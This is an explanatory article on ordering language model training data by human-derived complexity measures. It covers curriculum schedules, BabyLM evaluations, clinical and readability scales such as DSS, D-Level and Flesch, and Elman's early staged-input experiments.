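# Ordering language model training data by human-derived complexity measures

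## What a curriculum is and how its effect is measured

Curriculum learning means training a machine-learning model on examples in a chosen order, usually from easy to hard, instead of in random order. The idea comes from schooling, where students learn arithmetic before calculus. Researchers have applied it to models that learn language since the early 1990s, and also to image recognition, machine translation and robot control.

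Scales of difficulty for language already exist outside computer science. Child language researchers have recorded when children master various constructions. Speech therapists know which sentences are hard for people with language disorders, educators grade texts by reading level, and psychologists have asked people at what age they learned each of thousands of words. An experimenter can sort training text by any of these scales and test whether a model learns more from the sorted text. Results so far conflict, partly because researchers have used the word "curriculum" for different procedures and have measured different outcomes.

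### How a language model learns from text

Pretraining means training a model from scratch to predict words in ordinary text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A decoder model, such as GPT-2, reads from left to right and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An encoder model, such as BERT, receives a passage with some tokens hidden and predicts them from the context on both sides.

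The loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are. If a model gives probability 1/4 to the word that comes next, its loss on that word is −log(1/4), or about 1.39; a probability of 1 would give a loss of zero. Averaged over N tokens, the loss is L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token | context). Perplexity is exp(L), the same quantity on another scale. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens.

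Training lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the model processes a batch of examples, and the software computes the gradient (the direction in which to change each of the model's parameters, or internal numbers) and moves the parameters slightly that way. An epoch is one pass through the whole corpus. Chobey, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Can training neural language models on a curriculum with developmentally plausible data*, trained a decoder with 125 million parameters on about 919,000 sentences. With 32 sentences per batch, an epoch took 28,937 steps. Their shuffled model reached its lowest loss on held-out text after five epochs, and three more epochs did not lower it further.

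Encoders learn less from each pass because only the blanked-out words produce a loss. In *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, Meyer (2026) suggests that this sparser signal is one reason his encoder did worse than his decoder when trained on 10 million words but better when trained on 100 million. An ordering that helps one type of model may therefore not help the other.

Nearly all pretraining uses shuffled text. The gradient from 32 sentences is a noisy estimate of the gradient from the whole corpus, and the errors average out to zero when the sentences are chosen at random. Sorting removes that guarantee. A batch of two-word remarks to toddlers shifts the parameters towards two-word remarks, and later batches have to reverse the shift.

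Random order has effects of its own, though. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) splits each epoch's accumulated gradient into a part from the content of the examples and a part from their order. Even with shuffled data, the order part was about 2.8 times as large, and it cancelled out only over many epochs. The paper's runs lasted 5,000 epochs, while a language model on a small corpus often trains for about ten. If something similar happens in language models, two of them can end up noticeably different just because their data was shuffled differently. Seed variance is the spread between runs that differ only in shuffling or in their random starting parameters. One curriculum run and one shuffled run are not enough to distinguish a real effect from this spread.

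### Complexity measure and schedule

A curriculum consists of a complexity measure, which gives each sentence or text a number or rank, and a schedule, which turns these into an order of presentation. Sentence length is the most popular measure. Wang, Chen and Zhu (2020), in *A Survey on Curriculum Learning*, use this division to organise the field. Toborek, Seiffarth and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP*, applied a finer version of it to 107 curricula from 90 papers and found that researchers systematically underspecify their schedules. Two experiments with the same complexity measure may therefore have used quite different sequences of training text.

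The simplest schedule is a full sort, in which the model trains on the corpus from the easiest sentence to the hardest. If training continues past the first epoch, the experimenter must either repeat the sorted order or shuffle the corpus from then on. Many training recipes also lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter update, towards the end of training. With a full sort, the model then trains on the hardest text when it can change least.

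A phased schedule divides the ranked data into a few blocks, shuffles each block and trains on one block after another. Wang and colleagues note that researchers use this design less often, probably because it performs worse in many tasks. They suspect the model forgets the early blocks while it learns the later ones.

In a growing-pool curriculum, training starts on the easiest portion of the corpus and adds harder material, without removing the easy text, until the pool holds everything. This is the dominant design in the survey by Toborek and colleagues. The pool can grow block by block or continuously. The best-known continuous rule comes from *Competence-based Curriculum Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Platanios, Stretcu and colleagues, 2019), which defines the model's "competence" c(t) as the proportion of the ranked data that it may use at step t. Each batch is a random sample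 from that easiest proportion. Only the ranking matters, so the size of the gaps between sentences on the original scale has no effect.

They reasoned that as the pool grows, any newly added sentence becomes less likely to turn up in a batch, so new material should arrive more and more slowly. They made the growth rate inversely proportional to the size of the pool, dc/dt = P/c, where P is a constant. The solution is c(t) = √(2Pt + D). The curriculum starts at c₀ and should reach 1 at step T, which fixes D = c₀² and P = (1 − c₀²)/2T. The result is

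c(t) = min(1, √(t(1 − c₀²)/T + c₀²)).

Take c₀ = 0.01, so that training begins with the easiest 1% of the data, and T = 10,000. At step 2,500 the expression under the root is 0.25 × 0.9999 + 0.0001 = 0.250075, and its square root is 0.50. A quarter of the way through the curriculum, the model draws on half of the ranked data. Replacing the square root and the squares with higher roots and powers opens the pool faster, and a straight line opens it more slowly:

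| Step (T = 10,000, c₀ = 0.01) | Linear | Square root | Tenth root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 2% | 10% | 63% |
| 2,500 | 26% | 50% | 87% |
| 5,000 | 51% | 71% | 93% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Chobey and colleagues chose the tenth root because with lower roots the harder sources, such as Wikipedia, barely appeared in training. This made the curriculum weak, because by the formula 63% of their sentences were available after one hundredth of the planned steps.

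A growing pool also changes how often the model sees each sentence. The square-root rule implies that the easiest sentences appear about twice as often during the curriculum as in shuffled training, those in the middle of the ranking about equally often, and the hardest hardly at all. A gain may therefore come mostly from the selection of text, not its order. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) tried to separate the two effects. It took three curricula whose models had peaked early, collected the text used up to the peak, shuffled it and trained again. The shuffled subsets beat the ordinary random baseline, which suggests that selection helps, but the ordered versions did better still. The comparison somewhat favours the ordered runs, which were chosen for their peaks.

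Only the growing pool is strictly a curriculum under the formal definition that Bengio and co-workers proposed in 2009. They describe the data at step t as the full training distribution P reweighted by W_t, so that Q_t(z) ∝ W_t(z)P(z), and set three conditions: the entropy (diversity) of the data rises, no example's weight ever decreases, and the last stage is P itself. A full sort and a phased schedule don't meet these conditions because they drop easy text as training proceeds. Most papers call all three methods curricula, and also study the reversed curriculum, which runs the same ordering from hard to easy.

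### Fixed and model-dependent difficulty

Measures that come from people, such as readability scores, are set before training and do not change during it. Other measures depend on the model's state. In self-paced learning, the model trains on whichever examples currently give it the lowest loss, so the ranking changes as the model improves. A measure that comes from a model can also be fixed. Chobey and colleagues scored each sentence once, before training, by its average surprisal (the negative log probability of its words) under small helper models that had not trained on it.

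A fixed measure of difficulty makes an experiment easier to interpret. Toborek and colleagues point out that when difficulty depends on the model, a change in the average difficulty of the batches may reflect the schedule, the model's progress or both. Wang and colleagues object that fixed scores ignore feedback from the model, and that what is easy for people may not be easy for the model.

*Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning* (2018) proves that, for linear regression, training converges faster on examples that are easy by a fixed standard. But among examples that are equally difficult by that standard, it converges faster on those the current model gets wrong. This suggests that easy-first and hard-first ordering can both be right, depending on how difficulty is measured. No comparable proof covers large language models.

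### The BabyLM challenge

Much of the recent evidence comes from the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest to train language models on roughly the amount of language a child encounters. On the contest's website, the organisers contrast this with Chinchilla, a large model trained on 1.4 trillion words, well over 10,000 for every word a 13-year-old has heard. Entrants may use at most 100 million words in the Strict track and 10 million in the Strict-Small track. They can use the official corpus or assemble their own.

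*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes the official 100-million-word corpus for 2026. It contains 28.4 million words of child-directed speech from the CHILDES transcripts, 25.5 million from children's stories, 21.8 million from film subtitles and 15.3 million from Simple English Wikipedia. Most of the rest is adult conversation. The mixture has changed a good deal since the contest began in 2023, when CHILDES made up only 4% of the small corpus, so scores from different years are not directly comparable.

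Until 2025 the rules limited the size of the corpus but generally not how many times a model could train on it. Since then a second limit has applied to exposure, which counts every repetition. The limit is 100 million words in Strict-Small and 1 billion in Strict, or about ten epochs. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a thousand-word article that is read ten times, which is still one article in the corpus but counts as ten thousand words of exposure. Choshen and colleagues justify the cap on the grounds that children do not hear the same input hundreds of times, and that more computation brought higher scores in the 2024 contest, which favoured well-funded groups. The cap is also useful for curricula, because any easy text that a schedule repeats counts toward the limit.

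Two models can see the same amount of text but receive different numbers of updates. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that one official Strict baseline in the 2025 contest processed 131,072 tokens per batch and another 8,192, so the second made roughly sixteen times as many updates per epoch. A fair random-order baseline therefore has the same data, architecture and batch size as the curriculum model.

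### The tests

Perplexity on held-out text is the easiest test to run, but it does not show which parts of grammar a model has learned, so most small-model studies also use *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of minimal pairs such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. (An encoder does not directly give a sentence's probability, so testers usually blank out each word in turn and add up the log probabilities of the missing words.) The benchmark has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, covering 12 phenomena. One is the filler-gap dependency, the link between a moved phrase and the place where it is understood. For example, "Brett knew what many waiters find" is grammatical, but "Brett knew that many waiters find" is not. Guessing scores 50%, and individual people agree with the intended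 answer 88.6% of the time.

The sentences were generated from templates, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises them for having little structural variety and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues had already replied to the objection about meaning that both sentences in a pair are equally odd, so a difference in probability still reflects the grammar. The lack of variety is the more serious problem, because a model that scores high on these sentences may not do as well on natural ones.

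Fine-tuning tasks test what a model can be used for. The experimenter trains the model further on labelled examples, for instance to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and then measures its accuracy. This makes the result harder to attribute to pretraining, since the model may have learned the skill from the labelled examples. Some tasks also barely distinguish between models. On a pronoun task called WSC, all four Strict models that Meyer tested scored 63.46%, only slightly above the 61.54% from always giving the most common answer.

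Reading-time prediction tests whether the words that are difficult for a model are also difficult for people. Testers compute the surprisal of each word and correlate it with the time readers spend on it. Better language models do not necessarily predict reading times better. Charpentier and colleagues found that BLiMP scores rose with the amount of training text, while reading-time scores showed no strong relationship to it.

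Models trained on the smallest corpora score so close to chance on some tests that those tests can barely detect a curriculum's effect. In Meyer's results, the GPT-2 baseline scored 74.7% on BLiMP after training on the 100-million-word corpus and 65.2% after training on 10 million words. On EWoK, a test of basic world knowledge where guessing gives 50%, it scored 54.4% and 50.6%. If a curriculum doesn't change a score of 50.6%, that is only weak evidence that curricula have no effect.

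### Faster learning, better final models and different generalisation

Papers often say that a curriculum "helps" without specifying whether the model learned faster early on, performed better at the end of training, or generalised differently from the same text.

To show faster learning, an experimenter compares the curriculum model and the random baseline at several points during training. Since 2025, BabyLM entrants have had to save these intermediate versions every million words up to 10 million and at wider intervals after that. The unit of comparison matters because if a curriculum puts short sentences first and each batch holds 32 sentences, its model has seen fewer words after 1,000 steps than the baseline has. Platanios and colleagues reported that their curriculum reached the baseline's final translation quality in up to 70% less time. That figure excludes the time spent training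 the baseline, which they needed to do first because they set T to the step at which the baseline had reached about 90% of its final score.

A curriculum can speed up training without improving the final model. In the experiments in *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning*, the curriculum sped up early training in every case but improved generalisation only on the harder tasks. Platanios and colleagues found that a curriculum improved final translations by up to 2.2 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. They noted that earlier curricula for translation had mostly sped up training.

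When training exposure is limited, it is harder to tell whether a curriculum speeds up learning or improves the final model. If the random baseline is still improving when its budget runs out, a curriculum that only speeds up learning will appear to produce a better final model, even though a longer run might close the gap. This is a real gain in sample efficiency if the only question is how much a model learns from a fixed exposure, but it does not show that order changed what the model could eventually learn.

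Two models can have nearly the same average score but generalise differently. Warstadt and colleagues tested two older models, an LSTM and Transformer-XL, whose overall BLiMP scores were 69.8% and 69.6%. The LSTM scored 7 points higher on filler-gap dependencies and almost 10 points lower on ellipsis. These models differed in architecture and training data, but changing the order of the training data could in principle produce the same pattern.

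The 2023 BabyLM contest included a more direct test, MSGS, in which researchers fine-tune a model on examples that fit both a grammatical rule and a rule about surface features, such as whether a certain word is present. They then test the model on new examples where the two rules give different answers, to see which rule it learned. Without such a test, researchers usually look for differences among the 12 BLiMP phenomena or the 67 sets. With that many comparisons, a few sizeable gaps will appear by chance, so a claim based on such a gap needs either a prediction made in advance or the same gap in several runs with different seeds.

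## Measures of complexity from child language, language disorders and readability research

Most people would agree that "The man that the dog chased ran when it barked" is harder than "The dog barked", but they might disagree about why. The longer sentence has more words and clauses, separates "man" from its verb "ran" by four words, and uses two constructions that children learn late. Its vocabulary is hardly any harder. Researchers have built measures around each of these properties, and the measures often give conflicting results.

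Linguists distinguish between the complexity of a sentence and its difficulty for a particular person. *Learning from Impairment* (Brunato, 2024) traces the distinction to Östen Dahl, who called the two objective and agent-related complexity, and to Matti Miestamo, who called them absolute and relative complexity. Absolute complexity depends only on form, so two people who analyse a sentence with the same grammar will count the same number of clauses. Relative complexity is the difficulty for a particular speaker, listener or learner. For example, a sentence can be easy for a ten-year-old and very hard for a patient with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Developmental researchers usually treat structures that children master later as more complex, and *How Complex Is That Sentence?* (Covington, He and colleagues, 2006) defines complexity this way.

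The designers of most practical complexity scales chose formal features that are easy to count, then used evidence about people to rank or weight them. None of that evidence concerns language models, which don't have a toddler's memory and don't have to work out what "because" means from what happens around them.

### Utterance length

The psychologist Roger Brown popularised mean length of utterance (MLU) in 1973, in a study of three young children. The formula is

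MLU = number of morphemes / number of utterances.

A morpheme is the smallest unit that carries meaning, so "dogs" has two. Brown counted an irregular past such as "ran" as one. "The dog barked" therefore has 4 morphemes, and the longer example has 12, from ten words and two -ed endings. Brown used the average number of morphemes per utterance to divide early development into five stages, up to an average of about 4. He thought the average was a poor guide above that level, where nearly all written text falls, because length then depends more on the conversation than on the child's grammar.

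Kemper (1992) separates measures that assume longer means more complex from those that rank constructions by when they develop. The assumption fails for sentences like "I like red and blue and green and yellow", which has nine words but only one clause.

The mean length of utterance (MLU) of a single sentence is its length, which experimenters usually count in words or tokens instead of morphemes. In *Do Syntactic Categories Help in Developmentally Motivated Curriculum Learning for Language Models?*, Güven, Rogers and van der Goot (2025) list MLU among the "coarse proxies" in earlier BabyLM curricula. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) mentions sentence length and lexical diversity.

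### Developmental Sentence Scoring

In *Developmental Sentence Scoring*, Lee and Canter (1971) wanted to give speech clinics a way to measure a child's grammar and decide what to teach next. They objected that older measures emphasised length and paid little attention to syntax. They also thought isolated test items were not enough, because a child who can say "It fell down" in a test may drop the past tense when the same words come at the end of "Why didn't you tell me that it fell down?"

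The clinician records a conversation and takes 50 consecutive sentences, all different and each with a subject and a verb. Eight kinds of item earn points: indefinite pronouns, personal pronouns, main verbs, secondary verbs (such as infinitives), negatives, conjunctions, reversed word order in questions, and wh-words in questions. Later-developing forms earn more, up to 8 points each. An incorrect form earns nothing, and a sentence without any mistakes gets one extra point. The child's score is the mean:

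DSS = (1/50) Σ (points for the items in a sentence + sentence point).

Lee (1974) revised the weights in *Developmental Sentence Analysis*. Under the revised weights, "The dog barked" scores 3, with 2 for the past tense and 1 sentence point for being correct. In the longer example, "that" scores 6, "when" 8, "it" 1 and the three past-tense verbs 2 each, and the sentence point brings the total to 22. The 1971 weights give these two sentences 4 and 23. When Lee and Canter tested 160 children using the 1971 weights, the median score was 6.3 just after the third birthday and 11.1 just before the seventh.

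### Index of Productive Syntax

Hollis Scarborough published the Index of Productive Syntax (IPSyn) in 1990 to measure the range of a child's grammar. The scorer takes 100 utterances and looks for a fixed list of structures, in four groups: noun phrases, verb phrases, questions and negation, and sentence structure. Yang, MacWhinney and Ratner (2022), in *The Index of Productive Syntax*, describe the current version, which has 59 structures and gives credit for at most two instances of each:

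IPSyn = Σ min(nᵢ, 2),

where nᵢ is the number of creditable instances of structure i. The maximum is 118. A child who uses relative clauses twice gets as much credit for them as one who uses them twenty times, because the aim is to find out what the child can produce at all. Neither example sentence has an IPSyn score, since a score describes a whole sample.

### The D-Level scale

Sheldon Rosenberg and Leonard Abbeduto introduced the D-Level scale (D for developmental) in 1987. They surveyed research on language acquisition, arranged complex sentence types into seven levels, and used the scale to rate the conversation of adults with mild intellectual disability. Many sentences had no level, but this was not a problem because a speaker's rating was the highest level that appeared regularly.

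It became a problem when researchers wanted averages, for instance to study the link between simple sentences in early life and symptoms of Alzheimer's disease in old age. Covington and colleagues therefore revised the scale so that every sentence has a level, including a Level 0 that earlier researchers had added:

| Level | Structure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Simple sentence or question | The dog barked. |
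| 1 | Infinitive or -ing complement with the same subject | Try to brush her hair. |
| 2 | Coordination | John and Mary left early. |
| 3 | Finite clause as object, or relative clause on the object | John knew that Mary was angry. |
| 4 | Non-finite complement with its own subject, or comparative | I expect him to go. |
| 5 | Adjunct clause, such as one with "if" or "when" | They will play today if it does not rain. |
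| 6 | Complex subject | The man who cleans the rooms left early. |
| 7 | Structures from two different levels | The man that the dog chased ran when it barked. |

The last sentence is Level 7 because it combines a relative clause in its subject (Level 6) with a when-clause (Level 5).

The order of the levels comes only partly from observing children. Covington and colleagues note that nobody had mapped the acquisition of most English grammar in detail, so they, like Rosenberg and Abbeduto, filled the gaps with generalisations about grammar. They put "Try brushing her hair" on Level 1 after observing one two-year-old. They also swapped Levels 5 and 6, partly because the seven adults in the original study produced subordinate clauses with words like "if" but no complex subjects. A curriculum based on the 1987 scale would introduce these two constructions in the opposite order from one based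 on the revision. The revised scale can be applied more consistently. When four people rated 37 sentences, its reliability was 0.93, against 0.86 for the original.

### Dependency length and tree depth

A dependency parser is software that links each word to its head, the word it depends on grammatically. In "The dog barked", "the" depends on "dog" and "dog" depends on "barked". The main verb has no head. Tree depth is the largest number of links between the main verb and any other word. It is 2 in "The dog barked" and 4 in the long example, where the chain runs from "ran" through "man", "chased" and "dog" to "the".

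Dependency length is the distance between a word and its head, counted in words. Psycholinguists are interested in it because a reader may have to keep a word in memory until its partner arrives. Mi (2023), in *Mmi01 at The BabyLM Challenge*, gives the formula for the average:

ADD = (1/(n − s)) Σ |DDᵢ|,

where n is the number of words, s the number of sentences and DDᵢ the length of link i. Both links in the short example have length 1, so the average is 1. The long example has nine. "Man" is five words from "ran", "chased" four from "man", "that" three from "chased", "barked" three from "ran" and "when" two from "barked". The remaining four links join neighbours. The total is 21, and the average 21/9, or 2.33.

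Mi used average dependency distance to rank the ten sources in the 2023 BabyLM corpus, ordering whole sources rather than single sentences. Chobey and colleagues list tree depth among the measures used in earlier curricula for language-understanding tasks. Another of Mi's measures, the average number of dependents per word, doesn't capture sentence structure, because a sentence of n words always has n − 1 links and therefore an average of 1 − 1/n. If the software counts every word, this measure ranks texts exactly as average sentence length does.

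### Word norms and lexical diversity

Age-of-acquisition norms record when people learn each word. Victor Kuperman and co-workers published the best-known English set in 2012. They asked adults to estimate when they had learned each of about 30,000 words. Other norms use parents' reports of what their toddlers say. Psychologists need such figures because people tend to recognise early-learned words faster. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, used the Kuperman ratings to order training text, and scored a passage S of N words by the average:

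AoA(S) = (1/N) Σ AoA(wᵢ).

Both example sentences use only words that people learn early, so this measure barely separates them. Words without a rating are a practical problem. The toolkit that Elgaar and Amiri used gives them a value of 0, as if people knew them from birth, so some computer code and tables of numbers ranked among the "earliest" text.

The Zipf scale is a convenient way to express word frequency:

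Zipf(w) = log₁₀(occurrences of w per million words) + 3.

A word that occurs once per million words has a Zipf value of 3, and one that occurs a thousand times per million has a value of 6. Word frequencies for American English usually come from a corpus of film and television subtitles. By average Zipf value, the longer example is easier. Half of its words are among the most common in English ("the", "that", "when" and "it"), compared with a third of the words in the short sentence. Elgaar and Amiri also ordered text by this average, but from low to high, so that passages with rare words came first. They chose this order because the models they tested had, on average, a higher loss on passages with common words.

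Their third measure, verb variation, comes from research on second-language writing. It is the number of different verbs divided by the square root of the total number of verbs. The short example scores 1/√1 = 1 and the long one 3/√3 = 1.73. When no verb repeats, as in most single sentences, the score is the square root of the number of verbs, so it measures diversity only in longer passages. Elgaar and Amiri applied it to samples of 2,048 tokens.

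The oldest measure of lexical diversity is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It tends to fall as a text gets longer, because words repeat. Mi ranked sources of different sizes by this ratio, so size may have influenced the order.

MTLD, the measure of textual lexical diversity, avoids most of this problem. The software goes through a text and keeps a running type-token ratio. Each time the ratio drops to 0.72, it counts one "factor" and starts again, and any words left at the end count as a fraction of a factor. MTLD is the number of words divided by the number of factors, averaged over a forward and a backward pass. A higher value means the writer goes longer without much repetition.

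The longer example repeats only "the", so its ratio ends at 0.9. This counts as (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.72) = 0.36 of a factor and gives an MTLD of 28. The short example repeats nothing, so its factor count is zero and MTLD is undefined, because the formula divides by that count. MTLD needs passages of roughly a hundred words or more. *Beyond Random Sampling* used MTLD to order 10 billion tokens of pretraining text.

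### Readability formulas

Rudolf Flesch published his Reading Ease formula in 1948 to help writers judge whether adults would understand their prose:

Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words).

Higher scores mean easier text, and ordinary prose falls between 0 and 100. Flesch set the constants using passages on which schoolchildren had answered comprehension questions. The formula therefore combines two absolute properties with weights that reflect how hard readers found the text.

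All the words in both examples have one syllable, and the formula has no term for the longer sentence's relative clause. "The dog barked" scores 119.2 and the longer sentence 112.1, so both count as extremely easy. Replacing "man" with "doctor" would lower the longer sentence's score by 8.5 points, more than the 7.1-point gap between the two.

Gulpease is an Italian index from the 1980s. It uses letters instead of syllables, which are harder for software to count:

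Gulpease = 89 + (300 × sentences − 10 × letters) / words.

The scale runs from 0 to 100, again with higher scores for easier text. The constants suit Italian, but the formula can also be calculated for English. "The dog barked" has 12 letters and scores 149, far above the intended maximum, and the longer sentence has 37 letters and scores 82. When sentences are short, sentence length affects the score much more than in Flesch's formula. If word length stays constant, going from 5 to 10 words lowers the score by 30 points, but going from 30 to 35 lowers it by less than 2.

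Read-IT is a classifier for Italian, trained to distinguish an ordinary newspaper from one written for readers with limited literacy. It combines features of vocabulary, word forms and syntax into a score from 0 (easy) to 1 (difficult). Unlike Gulpease, it can account for subordinate clauses. In *On the impact of pretraining data ordering*, Dini, Domenichelli and colleagues (2026) sorted Italian sentences by Gulpease, by Read-IT and by length. They also describe a 2021 experiment in which Agrawal and colleagues ordered text for a BERT model by readability and lexical richness.

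Measures of this kind do not transfer easily between languages. Kriš and Šuppa (2025), in *SlovakBabyLM*, added the proportion of prepositions to their measures because a Slovak preposition determines the case ending of the noun that follows. They found no significant benefit from ordering text by metrics developed for English.

### Where the measures disagree

Two more sentences make the disagreements clearer. "Why doesn't he see me?" is one of Lee and Canter's examples, and "John's refusal of the drink angered Mary" comes from the D-Level scale. The table treats "doesn't" as one word and uses the 1974 weights for DSS:

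| Measure | The dog barked. | The man that the dog chased ran when it barked. | Why doesn't he see me? | John's refusal of the drink angered Mary. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 3 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| DSS points | 3 | 22 | 30 | 3 |
| D-Level (revised) | 0 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Tree depth | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Average dependency distance | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Verb variation | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Flesch (higher is easier) | 119 | 112 | 100 | 67 |
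| Gulpease (higher is easier) | 149 | 82 | 117 | 85 |

The question about "he" and "me" is the hardest of the four by DSS and ties for the easiest by D-Level. Lee gave points for "why", the negative, "does" and the reversed word order. Covington and colleagues gave every question the same rating as the corresponding statement, although they accept that children produce questions slightly later. With the 1971 weights, the question scores 20 and the man-and-dog sentence 23, so Lee's revision of the weights alone reversed their order.

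"John's refusal of the drink angered Mary" scores no higher on DSS than "The dog barked", because Lee's eight categories do not include nouns like "refusal". It is near the top of the D-Level scale. It is also the hardest of the four examples by Flesch, but only because "refusal", "angered" and "Mary" have more than one syllable.

These differences would determine which kind of text comes first in a real corpus. Güven and colleagues found that questions make up 7.8% of the sentences in the CHILDES transcripts of speech to children but only 0.04% of those in Simple English Wikipedia. Ordering by D-Level would put the simple questions at the start, while ordering by DSS would put many of them towards the end. Ordering by Flesch would put plain dialogue early even when the sentences have several clauses.

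Nearly all of these measures don't capture some differences that matter to people. "The man that chased the dog ran when it barked" has the same ten words as the original example, and the same length, DSS score, D-Level, tree depth and readability. Only the average dependency distance changes, from 2.33 to 2.0. Yet relative clauses like the one in the original, where the man is being chased, are especially hard for people with agrammatism, a form of aphasia that affects grammar. Therapists have built treatment sequences around such contrasts, and Brunato proposes using them to rank training data.

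Some differences matter to a child but perhaps not to a language model. Lee and Canter ranked question words largely by the concepts behind them, placing "who" early and "why" late because "why" requires an idea of causes. A model can learn where "why" occurs from the surrounding words alone. The clinical scales also measure what children say, whereas a training corpus corresponds to what they hear, and Covington and colleagues point out that children often understand sentences they cannot yet produce. The order in which children learn to produce sentences, even if measured perfectly, is therefore not necessarily the best order for presenting them to a model.

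### Adapting the clinical scales to training data

MLU, DSS, IPSyn and the original D-Level each use a language sample to describe a speaker, but a curriculum needs a score for each sentence, or at least for each block of text.

DSS is fairly easy to adapt because the clinician already scores every sentence before averaging. But a sentence's score is the sum of its points, so long sentences tend to score high whatever their structure. Dividing by the number of words would correct for this, but it would move short, dense questions even later in the training order. "Why doesn't he see me?" would have 6 points per word and the man-and-dog sentence 2.2. The scale also excludes fragments such as "Over there", which are common in conversation, so an experimenter would need a separate rule for them. The sentence point would be almost useless in edited text, where nearly every sentence is correct.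 The software would also have to break up long chains of clauses joined by "and", as Lee and Canter instruct clinicians to do.

IPSyn needs more changes because it counts each structure at most twice, so a sentence's value depends on which other sentences are in the sample. One solution is to score blocks of text instead of single sentences. Yang and colleagues found that 50-utterance samples have most of the same statistical properties as longer ones, so the blocks could be fairly small.

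Another solution is to give each structure its own difficulty. Yang and colleagues used 1,051 transcripts to fit a statistical model that relates a child's overall ability to the probability of earning 0, 1 or 2 points on each structure. An experimenter could use the resulting difficulty estimates to rank sentences by their hardest structure. The scale would still not distinguish well between adult sentences, because in one large study of typically developing children, scores levelled off at around three to three and a half years.

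Scoring millions of sentences also requires software. Finestack, Rohwer and colleagues (2020), in *Using Computerized Language Analysis to Evaluate Grammatical Skills*, explain to clinicians how to compute DSS and IPSyn automatically, and Yang and colleagues cite an accuracy of over 95% on individual IPSyn items. Those programs work on transcripts of children's speech, whereas Boisclair (2011), in *SYCORAX*, built a DSS-based analyser for general English text. Boisclair criticised earlier programs for looking only at the words immediately around each item.

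Despite these tools, no published experiment appears to have ordered language model training data by D-Level, IPSyn or DSS. Güven and colleagues came closest. They wrote about 300 search patterns to sort sentences into 13 syntactic categories, and grouped the categories into three stages of acquisition. The patterns covered 71% of the sentences in CHILDES.

The revised D-Level scale would need the least adaptation because it already gives every sentence a level. But it has only eight levels, so in a corpus the size of the one Chobey and colleagues used (about 919,000 sentences), each level would hold more than 100,000 sentences on average. Sorting the whole corpus by level would therefore leave most of the order to be set randomly or by a second measure such as length. The scale is better suited to a phased schedule or a pool that grows one level at a time.

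## Early experiments on starting with simple sentences

The first well-known experiment with a language curriculum used a cruder scale than the clinical ones. Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, counted a sentence as complex if it had a relative clause and simple otherwise. He wanted to know whether a neural network could learn grammar just by predicting the next word. His network succeeded only if it started with simple sentences or with a poor memory. Two other researchers repeated the work a few years later and could not reproduce the benefit.

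### Elman's five phases

Elman used a simple recurrent network, which reads one word at a time. Its 70 hidden units combined the current word with a copy of their values from the previous word. This copy, called the context layer, was the network's only memory of the sentence so far. The network had about 7,000 adjustable weights, compared with 125 million in the decoder that Chobey and colleagues trained. Each word switched on a single input unit, so the input didn't indicate whether the word was a noun or a verb, singular or plural.

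An artificial grammar generated the sentences from about two dozen words. Verbs agreed with their subjects, some verbs required an object while others could not take one, and relative clauses could contain further relative clauses. The sentences ranged from "cats chase dogs" to "dogs see boys who cats who mary feeds chase". To predict a verb that follows a relative clause, the network has to retain whether the noun before the clause was singular or plural.

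When Elman trained the network on the full mixture of simple and complex sentences from the start, it failed even on its training sentences. It sometimes got a distant main verb right but a nearby verb wrong, as in "boys who the girl chase see the dog". Elman then split training into five phases, each with five passes through 10,000 new sentences. The share of complex sentences rose from 0% in the first phase to 25%, 50%, 75% and finally 100%.

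This time the network learned the grammar. Elman compared its predictions with word probabilities estimated from the training data and found an average cosine similarity of 0.852, where 1 is a perfect match. The network also did well on new sentences with a range of structures. He replicated both the earlier failure and this success several times with different starting weights, architectures and learning settings.

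### Limited memory and "less is more"

Elman thought staged input was a poor model of childhood. Children hear complex sentences from the beginning, and he doubted that adults simplify their grammar much when they talk to them. But a child's memory does change, so in a second experiment he used the full mixture throughout and limited the network's memory instead. In the first phase, he wiped the memory after every third or fourth word by setting all the context units to 0.5. He widened this window to 4–5, 5–6 and 6–7 words in the next three phases, and stopped wiping the memory in the fifth. The first phase took 12 passes instead of five, but the final performance was as good as with staged sentences.

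He gave the same explanation for both results. A network with a short memory can learn only from short sentences and fragments, and the rest of the text is noise to it. Short sentences are enough to teach the difference between nouns and verbs, singular and plural, and the various types of verb. Once the network has learned these distinctions, fewer wrong solutions are available to it when it trains on sentences with relative clauses.

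The early phases matter so much because a network of this kind becomes harder to change as it learns. For an output unit i, the change in the weight from unit j is

Δwᵢⱼ = η × f′(netᵢ) × errorᵢ × aⱼ,

where η is the learning rate, aⱼ is the activity of unit j, and f′ is the slope of unit i's S-shaped response curve. The slope is 0.25 when the unit's output is 0.5, which is roughly where training begins, but only about 0.01 when the output is 0.99. The same error then changes the weight 25 times less.

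This also means that a bad start can do lasting damage. Elman's example is "exclusive or", a function that gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. If the experimenter holds back the case where both inputs are 1, the network learns "or" instead and usually can't correct itself later. Simple sentences carry a similar risk. In "cats chase dogs", the verb agrees with the noun just before it, and a network could learn that as the rule. The rule fails for "boys who chase dogs see girls" if only one of "boys" and "dogs" is made singular, because "see" agrees with "boys".

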